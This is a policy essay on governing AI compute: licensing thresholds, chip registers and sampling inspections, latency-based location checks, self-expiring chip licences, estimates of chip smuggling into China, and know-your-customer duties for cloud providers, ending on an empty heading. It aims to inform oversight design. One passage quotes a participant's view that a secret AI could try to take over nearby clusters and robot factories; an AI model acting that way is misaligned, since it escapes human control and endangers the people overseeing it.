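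Kapoor and Narayanan argue that developers could easily ignore a licensing law and also that the law would protect incumbents from competition. These claims are in tension, because a law that is easy to ignore will not keep competitors out. Both could still be true if honest small companies gave up while criminals carried on, which would be the worst result for everyone except the incumbents. Whether that happens depends mostly on the licensing threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, a small company couldn't afford the training run anyway, so the licence would make little difference to it. At 10^24, lawyers and safety plans could take up a large part of its budget, while Google or OpenAI would hardly notice the expense.

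### What the alternatives could prevent

Critics of hardware licensing have proposed regulating almost every other stage of AI development and use. The main alternatives stop different things:

| Alternative | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses | Harm by businesses that follow the law, such as unfair hiring software | Criminals, and models that act outside their developers' control |
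| Developer liability | Careless releases by companies with assets to lose | Harm too large to pay for, or impossible to trace |
| Duties on companies | Poor testing and security at known developers, whatever their methods | Developers nobody has identified, and those abroad |
| Stronger defences | Attacks of a kind that defenders have prepared for, whichever model the attacker used | New kinds of attack, and loss of control |

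Rules on uses and developer liability cost little and leave people free to build what they like. They suit the harms most people encounter, and courts can adapt liability to methods no regulator foresaw. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that compute would still matter under liability, because a court might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen serious harm. But lawsuits come too late to prevent the catastrophes that supporters of licensing fear, and they don't deter terrorists.

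Duties on companies deal more directly with the weaknesses of a training threshold. A law could require any company that spends more than a set sum on AI research to test and secure all its models. The company could not avoid these duties by training a smaller model and using more inference. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends that developers report harmful incidents and that outside auditors check their claims under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without hiring a much larger staff. For the few companies at the frontier, this could achieve much of what a licence is meant to. But if an auditor reports that a model is dangerous, the company can carry on unless an official has the power to stop the model's training or release. Giving an official that power would amount to licensing the company instead of its chips.

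Stronger defences are the only alternative here that doesn't depend on finding the developer. A laboratory that makes DNA to order can refuse to make the genes of a dangerous virus, and a software company can repair a flaw before an attacker uses it. Both measures work even against a model that somebody trained on eight chips in a garage. They take years to put in place, and defenders have to guess which attacks are coming. A licence that delayed the first dangerous model by three years would give defenders three more years to prepare, but they would have to use that time, because almost anyone might be able to get such a model afterwards.

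## Whether governments can keep track of the chips

A licence can delay a dangerous model only if the authorities know where the chips are, and no public record shows who holds most of the chips already sold. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches. One is to control the movement of the hardware, which takes auditors, registers and inspectors. The other is to change the design of the chips, which could produce chips whose location can be verified, or that stop working if nobody renews their permission.

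### Factory records, registers and resale

Factory records are the closest to being ready. An auditor at TSMC or a packaging firm would compare the silicon wafers going in with the finished chips coming out, then check each shipment against a list of licensed customers. Only a few companies would have to share records, and they already keep most of them for their own purposes. Plan A would add foreign auditors. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls this the easy part of the deal because the factories are all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of the two.

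Auditors would have trouble verifying how many chips fail testing. If a factory makes 10 million chips a year and overstates its failures by one percentage point, it can sell 100,000 unrecorded chips. Auditors would need to see the failed chips destroyed, or test a sample themselves.

Even a perfect factory record may not show who ends up running the chips. Epoch AI, which estimates who owns the world's AI chips, explains that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler and not the firm that will run the chips. It also cannot assign a significant minority of the world's AI compute to any named owner. Much of that compute probably belongs to small cloud companies, of which there are dozens.

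A register would extend the record from the factory to each later owner. It would need a reliable way to identify every chip, but a printed serial number is easy to remove or copy. *OHGOOD*, a forum post proposing a body to coordinate compute governance, suggests identifiers that disable the chip if removed, or at least leave visible damage. It also suggests putting a secret cryptographic key in a tamper-resistant part of each chip, as Apple does in its devices. An inspector could then send the chip a random number and check that it returned the right signature, which no other chip could produce.

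The hardware for tracking chips is more developed than the law. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips already contain cryptographic keys that customers use to confirm they are running on genuine hardware. But no government appears to have a complete register of the AI chips on its own territory. A register would also become inaccurate whenever an owner failed to report a sale or falsely reported chips as broken. Because some chips do break, an owner of 100,000 could plausibly write off a few thousand a year, and the authorities would stop looking for those chips unless the owner had to hand them in.

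Under Plan A, owners would have to ask permission before reselling chips. American export law already requires this for some transfers abroad, but a company in Texas can sell its used H100s to another Texan company without asking anyone. An approved buyer may be a front for somebody else, and a resale rule has little effect where the police don't enforce it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. In 2024 American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers offering them there, some of which could supply hundreds at a time. The American government can't enforce a resale rule against those sellers without China's help, which Plan A assumes but current export controls don't have.

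### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspectors need not look at every chip. Suppose the owner of a data centre has secretly sold a fraction *f* of its registered chips. An inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. The probability that at least one is missing is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of the chips in a data centre are missing, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding out. If 1% are missing, it takes about 300 checks to have the same chance, and if 0.1% are missing, about 3,000. The size of the data centre makes almost no difference to these numbers. Sampling is therefore very good at exposing an owner who has sold off a large part of a shipment, but poor at exposing small, steady losses, which can still add up to many chips (0.1% of 20 million is 20,000).

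*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could start physical inspections immediately if they had access to the buildings. Access is hard to get because it requires either the host country's consent or a condition in the sales contract. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes visits as effective but recommends reserving them for high-risk exports because they are so labour-intensive. An inspector could direct a video walk-through from an office at lower cost, but the operator might stage it or generate the pictures with AI.

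The inspector, not the operator, has to choose which serial numbers to check, and has to be looking for missing or illegal chips. Epoch AI describes how a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted to China.

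Even careful sampling covers only the buildings on the inspector's list. Inspectors will not find chips that an owner keeps in an undeclared warehouse, but they may discover that the chips are missing from their registered location.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is meant to establish where a chip is without an inspector having to visit. In the version IAPS describes, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

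Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. A reply from Johor should take a few milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make light travel faster, so a fast, properly signed reply is good evidence that the chip isn't in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or behind a congested connection in Johor.

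Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip with an honest operator is usually much closer than the limit suggests. But a radio link can be faster than fibre, since signals travel about 300 km per millisecond in air. A cautious regulator would treat a 10-millisecond reply as a limit of 1,500 km, which still excludes Shenzhen. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there could come from China. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, but only if the chip's replies are fast enough.

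Location checking was the technical control closest to ready in late 2026. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that locates chips using reply times and the chips' existing security features, starting with its Blackwell generation. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it is useful to owners who want to find stolen chips but not against owners who smuggle them. The Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported chips.

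The checks depend on each chip's key staying secret. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, someone who extracted the key could use another machine at the permitted location to sign replies while the real chip was elsewhere. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it never replied, but the authorities would then know which owner to visit, provided that chips that haven't been smuggled rarely stop replying. Even a correct location doesn't show who is renting the chip.

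IAPS argues that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can evade it, because it can still make smuggling more expensive. This is persuasive for export controls, where each extra cost reduces the number of chips China gets, but less so for a ban on dangerous training, where one successful evasion could defeat the ban's purpose.

### Chips that need their permission renewed

Governments might not have to find a stolen chip if it stopped working by itself. Aguirre's proposal and, eventually, Plan A's switches rely on this. In 2024 James Petrie, a researcher who designs hardware controls, described a simple version called offline licensing. A regulator issues a signed digital licence for a specific chip and a fixed amount of computation. The chip's firmware, the basic software that runs it, checks the signature and counts the work done. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until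 it receives a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection, since the owner could load the licence from a memory stick.

Petrie thought chipmakers could add this to some existing chips through a firmware update within about a year. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. As of December 2026, no manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that need a government's licence to keep running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers a wider range of such controls, including ways to verify how chips are connected into a cluster, which matters because large training runs need very fast connections.

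An owner who physically holds a chip has time to attack it. Petrie accepted that such an attack could defeat the firmware version of the control, but doubted that anyone could do this cheaply and reliably to thousands of chips. If Petrie is right, the control would suit rules aimed at large clusters. It would be much less useful for the MIRI treaty, which requires registration at only 16 H100-equivalents, because a skilled team might well defeat it on 16 chips. Owners of older chips could also avoid the control by refusing the firmware update.

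A regulator would also have to choose how long each licence lasts. With ninety-day licences, a thief who took chips on the day of renewal could finish a ninety-day training run before the chips stopped working. One-day licences would limit the thief to a day's use, but if the licensing office failed for a day, every chip that depended on it would shut down, including those used by hospitals and banks. Anyone who stole the key that the regulator uses to sign licences could license all the missing chips.

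### How many chips have already leaked

Smugglers have moved many AI chips into China despite the weaker tools governments have used, mainly export paperwork, company checks and prosecutions. Epoch AI estimates that they had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

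Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. For the first, it added up allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for claims that might be false or exaggerated and raised it for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. For the second, it estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

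The weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that investigators notice. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Detecting tax evasion is quite different from detecting chip smuggling, so the figure is closer to an educated guess than a measurement.

Other estimates agree fairly well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS, so the three estimates are not independent.

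Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware is equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers reached China, but other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the total did. The charges have not been proven in court. A much smaller case, involving Hao Global, ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China.

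The other large case is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's equipment covered only about 86,000. The other 50,000 were mostly newer models, with the combined computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may be in China, or they may have been in storage or on their way to another site when Nvidia counted. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a network of owners who may have ties to China, which raises suspicion but does not show where the chips are.

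An inspector with a register of chips could quickly detect a large gap between the register and the hardware. If 50,000 of 136,000 registered chips were missing, checking ten serial numbers at random would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. Explaining the gap would take longer, but the authorities would know about it within a day. Journalists revealed the gap at Megaspeed after the company had spent $4.6 billion on hardware.

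Smaller leaks would be harder to stop. C4ADS searched Chinese government purchasing records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had hidden the chips inside contracts for much larger purchases. C4ADS also found 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million over three years. These quantities hardly matter for training a frontier model, but 56 chips, if each were equivalent to an H100, would be more than three times the MIRI treaty's registration threshold.

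Chip smuggling rose from 2024 to 2025, partly because tighter controls made it more profitable. Epoch AI does not predict whether it will keep rising, because the US government has since allowed more legal sales and prosecutors have broken up some of the largest smuggling operations.

### The chips that Plan A expects to miss

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips if they cooperated. Alexander explains that most of the chips sit in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a city, where they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

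The remaining 1.5% is a lot of hardware. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report Epoch AI's August 2026 estimate of about 20 million AI chips worldwide, of which 1.5% is 300,000. Other estimates of the stock give different numbers:

| Date | World stock | 1.5% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 22 million H100-equivalents | 330,000 |
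| August 2026, Satariano and colleagues | 20 million chips | 300,000 |
| End of 2026, if the stock grew 2.5-fold in the year | 55 million H100-equivalents | 825,000 |
| Start of 2029, in the Plan A scenario | 200 million H100-equivalents | 3 million |

The August figure looks low beside the others, perhaps because it counts physical chips, and one of the newest chips has the computing power of more than two H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower figure in January 2026, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would leave at least 225,000 hidden. The 2.5-fold growth is Epoch AI's estimate of how much the computing power of new chips sold has risen each year since 2024. The total stock may have grown a little faster or slower.

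Three hundred thousand H100s could complete a training run of almost 10^27 FLOP in ninety days, about ten times the threshold in Biden's executive order. A government that missed 1.5% of the chips would therefore leave enough untracked for a secret run larger than most safety proposals would allow. Plan A treats hidden chips as less of a threat because it compares their number with the number of legal ones. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029.

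Those 500,000 chips are only 0.25% of the world's 200 million, not 1.5%. Alexander applies the 98.5% estimate to all existing chips in one passage but to China's chips in another. If China held about a sixth of the world's chips, 500,000 would be 1.5% of its share, which suggests that the estimate makes more sense country by country.

On that reading, the smuggling figures cast serious doubt on the 98.5% estimate. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled, tracers who found every legal chip would still have to find about 95% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. But the deal begins several years later, and chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would make up only about 0.3% of the stock in 2029. Chips that went untracked in the last years before the deal would matter more, because a government that expected to sign it would then have a strong reason to hide them. A register set up in 2027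 would therefore support the 98.5% estimate much better than one set up on the day of signing.

Present knowledge is far short of 98.5%, though no government has yet used its full powers to look. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that researchers at Epoch AI mapped thirteen of the largest American data centres from satellite pictures, building permits and other documents, mostly by examining the cooling equipment. The sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the chips delivered worldwide by November 2025. The researchers were 80% confident that the true capacity lay between 66% and 150% of their estimates. This method can find a giant data centre, but it is not precise enough to detect the removal of 10,000 chips from one.

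A hidden site could be detected by its electricity use. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts the total use of a data centre at roughly twice that of its chips. If 300,000 hidden H100s were in one place, they would need about 420 megawatts, which would be very hard to conceal. If they were spread over a hundred buildings, each building would need about 4 megawatts, much like an ordinary small data centre. The connections between the chips would then be much slower, which would hold back a single training run but not experiments or the running of finished models. The difficulty of detecting scattered chips is one reason to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings later, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers tracking the more promising approach.

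One of the scenario's authors told a reader that a covert project, even if well prepared, would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team's best guess is a 10% chance that such a project would develop AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. By its estimates, an open breakdown of the deal is a much bigger danger, with about a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken by then.

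The 10% depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a project with a thirtieth of the compute could match what the leading laboratories had before the deal in about three years. The project would still have to go well beyond that level, but its chances would be better if Plan A failed to slow algorithmic progress. The paper also predicts better detection methods by 2040, including working lie detectors, though nobody can yet guarantee those.

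A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the group worries too much. He puts the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%, and expects both governments to know this and not try. He also believes that most chips break after about five years of use. If he is right, a project that hid its chips in 2029 would need new ones around 2034, and by then auditors would be watching the factories. His figures are guesses, but replacing chips is a real problem for any project that Alexander expects to take more than ten years.

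The same participant would have governments destroy the factories and much of the existing hardware. Kokotajlo answered that 100,000 hidden chips would then give their owner a larger advantage over everyone else. The participant replied that Plan A would also make a secret AI more dangerous, because the AI could try to take over the large legal clusters and robot factories around it. Both points seem correct, so the number of missing chips is a poor measure of the danger unless we also know what other hardware exists.

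### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back-door" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for sale in China under American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia had already developed tracking and remote-shutdown technology. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

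A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that governments should not require such features. He wrote that a built-in switch outside the owner's control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that would have given the government access to private calls. Researchers found serious weaknesses in it. Reber considered the software that lets people find or erase a lost phone to be different, because the owner chooses to use it.

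People who design hardware controls reply that a licence check, unlike a back door, need not be secret, because its design could be published for outsiders to test. They also say the controls need not give anyone access to a customer's work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes checks that could let auditors evaluate a model without obtaining its weights, which would accommodate developers' concerns about security and trade secrets. Better protection for a chip's keys could also make the chip harder for thieves to misuse.

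The security objection is weak against location checks because the chip only has to sign a random number quickly. A hacker who intercepted the exchange could neither read the customer's data nor stop the chip. Nvidia's own location software suggests that the company accepts the method if customers can decline it. Customers may still dislike telling the US government where their equipment is.

Reber's objection is much stronger against a switch that halts chips. Publishing the switch's design does not protect the key that operates it, and the key becomes more worth stealing as the switch covers more of the world's hardware. Offline licensing avoids sending a "stop" command over the internet, but an attacker could still halt the chips by preventing the regulator from issuing renewals. A system could divide the key among several parties so that a thief had to steal from all of them. Plan A cannot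 easily do this between its two main members, because each must be able to halt the other's chips without the other's consent. Each government would therefore hold enough to shut down the hardware, so a thief would need to steal from only one of them.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose such features, since foreign customers may not buy a chip that the US government can turn off. The H20 affair suggests that mere suspicion of such a feature can hurt sales. The United States allowed sales of the chip again in July 2025, but Epoch AI notes that China then restricted imports. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy from Chinese manufacturers, so the back-door allegation may have been more of a pretext than a reason. A real off switch would give China an actual reason, and any customer who turned to Huawei because of it would own chips that the US government could not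 stop or track.

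## Whether cloud providers can check their customers

A location check can confirm that a chip is in the right building, but not who is using it. If the chip is rented out, the cloud provider that bills the customer is the company most likely to know. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to check any customer renting enough compute to train a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further, proposing that providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Airlines already do something similar for governments when they verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding.

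Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers guard their buildings and networks against model theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. Reporting to the government is a separate duty, since a provider can keep records without sending them to anyone.

A cloud provider can end a customer's access during a training run, which Egan and Heim count as an advantage of renting chips out over exporting them.

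### Following one large order

Suppose a company asks an American provider for 40,000 H100s for ninety days, and the law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform about 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $170 million. Customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the provider knows the order will cross the threshold before any chip starts running.

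On Egan and Heim's list, the identity check comes first. The provider collects the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and anyone who ultimately owns or controls the company, it also collects a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It compares all this with official registries. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for, and whether the company will sublet any of it.

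The provider keeps this file and a record of the chips and hours the customer uses. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider reports a customer to the government only if the customer fits a "high-risk" profile that officials have defined. Warning signs could include being on an export blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for much more compute than today's leading models needed. An ambitious start-up with new foreign investors might show several of these signs without having done anything wrong. Heim and colleagues add that regulators might require a report on every very large training run.

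The provider continues to verify the customer's account while the chips are running. If the customer said it would train several small models, the provider checks whether the customer's use of the chips fits that description. If it doesn't, the provider asks for an explanation and may refer the case to the regulator.

The last function, refusal, would turn these checks into licensing. The provider could withhold the 40,000 chips until the customer proved the government had approved the run. It could also stop a single job or reduce the customer's allowance while somebody investigated. Heim and colleagues think the American government would need new legal powers to use providers this way against domestic developers, and suggest a procedure for appeals.

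For customers who start small and grow, Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer running 20,000 H100s at 40% of full speed would set off the first warning after 72 days and the second after 116, and would cross the threshold after 145. If it hadn't passed the identity check by then, the provider would end its access. Egan and Heim expect few such cases, because most customers need either far less than the threshold or far more. That was reasonable in 2023 for a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4, a run estimated to cost $50 million, but it would be less reasonable for a much lower threshold.

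### What a provider can learn without reading customers' data

Billing records are the simplest evidence and among the hardest for a customer to falsify. They show which chips the customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the computation. A customer that rented 2,000 H100s for ninety days could perform at most 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP on 16-bit numbers. From the billing records alone, the provider can tell that the customer didn't train a model with 10^26 FLOP using only those chips.

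Billing records are weaker evidence that a customer did train a large model. The company with 40,000 chips might have used them for hundreds of experiments or to run a chatbot. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, so a customer billed for 2 x 10^26 FLOP might have trained a model with 5 x 10^25.

Cloud providers can also get clues about a customer's workload from how the chips are connected and used. According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run in 2024 was likely to use tens of thousands of chips on a fast network. The chips would work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, exchanges messages with its users all day. Chips also use more electricity when they are working, though not in strict proportion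 to the number of operations.

In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, large and small commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect this data to improve their services. In most cases, a law could therefore require providers to use data they already hold, without giving them new access to customers' machines.

Providers cannot tell from any of these measurements what a model is learning. Without looking at the customer's code or data, for instance, a provider would have had to rely on the customer's word about whether a model fell under Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological data. Providers generally promise not to look, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses chip features to prevent them from doing so. The same technology may eventually let a customer prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret, but Heim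 and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

### How accurately software can recognise training

Workload classification software infers from usage data whether a machine is training a model, running one or doing something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed a reliable, privacy-preserving method as an unsolved problem. In the best-known earlier result, classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, which have more varied hardware and software. They also thought that a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

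Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported a larger test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They did 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, including the H100 and the newer B200. The workloads included language models, image generators, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they recorded nine measurements that the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving in and out. Their classifier used half a minute of these readings at a time to predict whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

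Those rates would still produce many false alarms, because most jobs in a data centre are not undeclared training runs. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 100 are undeclared training runs. The software would flag 99 of those 100, along with about 300 of the other 9,900 jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Watching each job for longer should help if the errors are random, but a simulation that resembles training for half a minute may well resemble it all day. Software this accurate is good enough for choosing which customers to question, but a provider would need more evidence before ending a customer's access.

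The result also depends on customers' honesty. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on the hardest unfamiliar workloads, which they had disguised, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

They did find that training was easier to spot on several chips than on one, because the chips have to exchange data during training. That is encouraging for large runs, although their biggest machine had eight chips and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. There is also a physical reason to expect some difference to last. Training takes about three times as much computation per word as running a finished model (inference), because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. But this helps only if the provider can tell how much text the machine is processing. Developers also keep changing how they train, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and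 inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge, so any classifier would need regular retesting.

### Several providers, resellers and hidden owners

A provider sees only its own part of a customer's work, so if a developer rents from three companies, none of them knows its total. Egan and Heim find this somewhat less worrying because developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster to scattered chips. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed so far, because a high rate reveals the capacity for a large run before the total does. Neither this preference nor measuring speed removes the need to add up a customer's compute across providers.

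Resellers create a different gap, because the provider's customer is another cloud company and the developer is the reseller's customer. The provider can ask the reseller who is renting the chips, but it has to trust the answer or check it. With two resellers in between, the provider depends on two other companies to do their checks properly.

Shell companies make it harder to find out who owns a customer. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal rule that took effect in January 2024 would help, because it required companies registered in the United States to disclose their owners. But the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. Egan and Heim also suggested that the government could investigate suspicious customers itself, since very few companies order frontier amounts of compute. I expect this would work for a few dozen orders a year, but not for the thousands that a low threshold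 would cover.

### Developers that own their data centres

A company that trains a model in its own data centre has no outside provider to check it. How serious this gap is depends on the share of frontier training that runs on rented hardware, and no published estimate of that share appears to exist. According to Heim and colleagues, in early 2024 Google and Meta mostly supplied their own compute, while OpenAI used Microsoft's and Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's. Two of these four developers therefore depended on other companies' data centres, but that count doesn't show how much compute each developer used.

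Even those two were not ordinary customers, because Microsoft and Amazon had close financial ties to the developers they would have had to check. Providers and developers also both stood to gain from faster progress. Heim and colleagues think this creates unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their suggestions include outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, surprise inspections, a register of chips, and operating licences for the providers themselves. Competition authorities could also restrict the closest partnerships.

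Egan and Heim want large technology companies to keep the same records of their own compute use as of their customers', though they expect this to require new legal authority. Such records would help an investigator after an accident, but the company would be checking itself.

Classification is also harder to trust when the developer owns the machines. A cloud customer usually can't change the readings its provider takes from the chips, but an owner can change the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari's method would therefore need either hardware that protects the readings from the owner or electricity measurements taken from outside the chip.

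*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) tested a probe that measures the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Gargiulo recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen open-weight language models and twenty-five other kinds of program. Software could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. But a regulator could hardly attach a probe like this to every chip in a large data centre.

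*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a meter measuring a whole building's power use can reveal AI training. During training, the chips repeatedly calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle of about one second. The detection software looks for this rhythm and tracks changes in its speed. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

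If 1% of five-minute periods gave a false alarm, each site would still have about three a day, so an inspector would have to combine readings over longer periods. The larger weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues simulated all their power data instead of measuring it at a real data centre. Other programs with a similar pattern of power use can also set off the alarm. A meter on the building can't show who ordered a training run or how capable the resulting model is. For developers with their own hardware, enforcing a licence would depend on inspectors and chip registers, with the meter as a useful addition.

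### Providers in other countries

An American rule applies to many foreign data centres because American companies own them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough power for a large AI training run, and say American technology companies own most of them. But only a minority contain AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. If only American companies made strict checks, customers who value privacy could move to foreign ones.

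Washington could respond by withholding chips from countries that don't require similar checks, which Heim and colleagues call a "club approach". The export rule of November 2026 takes a similar approach by requiring chip sellers to ask how foreign data centres check for Chinese customers. The threat works only while the United States and its allies control the best chips, and it has less effect on a Chinese provider that uses Huawei chips.

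Countries that want the same checks may object to sending the results to the US government. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which could agree to share some information with the US government. This should be easier for Europe to accept, but the two governments would have to agree on which customers looked dangerous.

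### The American rule proposed in January 2024

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposed rule that would require cloud providers to check their customers. It combined two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services anonymously. The second, Executive Order 14110, added the requirement to report foreign customers who train large models.

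The proposed identity checks had no compute threshold, so a small web host with no AI chips would have had to run much the same checks as a company renting out 40,000 H100s. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that providers would have had to verify their foreign customers and investigate anyone who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. The law firm Miller Chevalier adds that foreign resellers would have needed their own identity-check programmes, that American providers could not have kept working with a reseller without one, and that providers would have had to certify their programmes every year. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commerce Department could also have prohibited or restricted certain foreign accounts.

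Industry had until 29 April 2024 to comment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to separate the AI provisions from the rules against hacking, because each was complex enough to need its own consultation. It also argued that good security practices would prevent more abuse than identity checks, so it supported the "abuse deterrence programs" that the draft also provided for. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups objected to the collection of identity documents and the routine disclosure of customer records.

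Heim and colleagues kept their proposal separate from the broader identity checks, which critics had already called ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American competitiveness. Separating the AI provisions, as the Chamber wanted, would have been a good first step toward a narrower rule.

The department appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks were based on an order he issued in 2021, so the revocation did not by itself rule them out.

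### Small providers, and records about competitors

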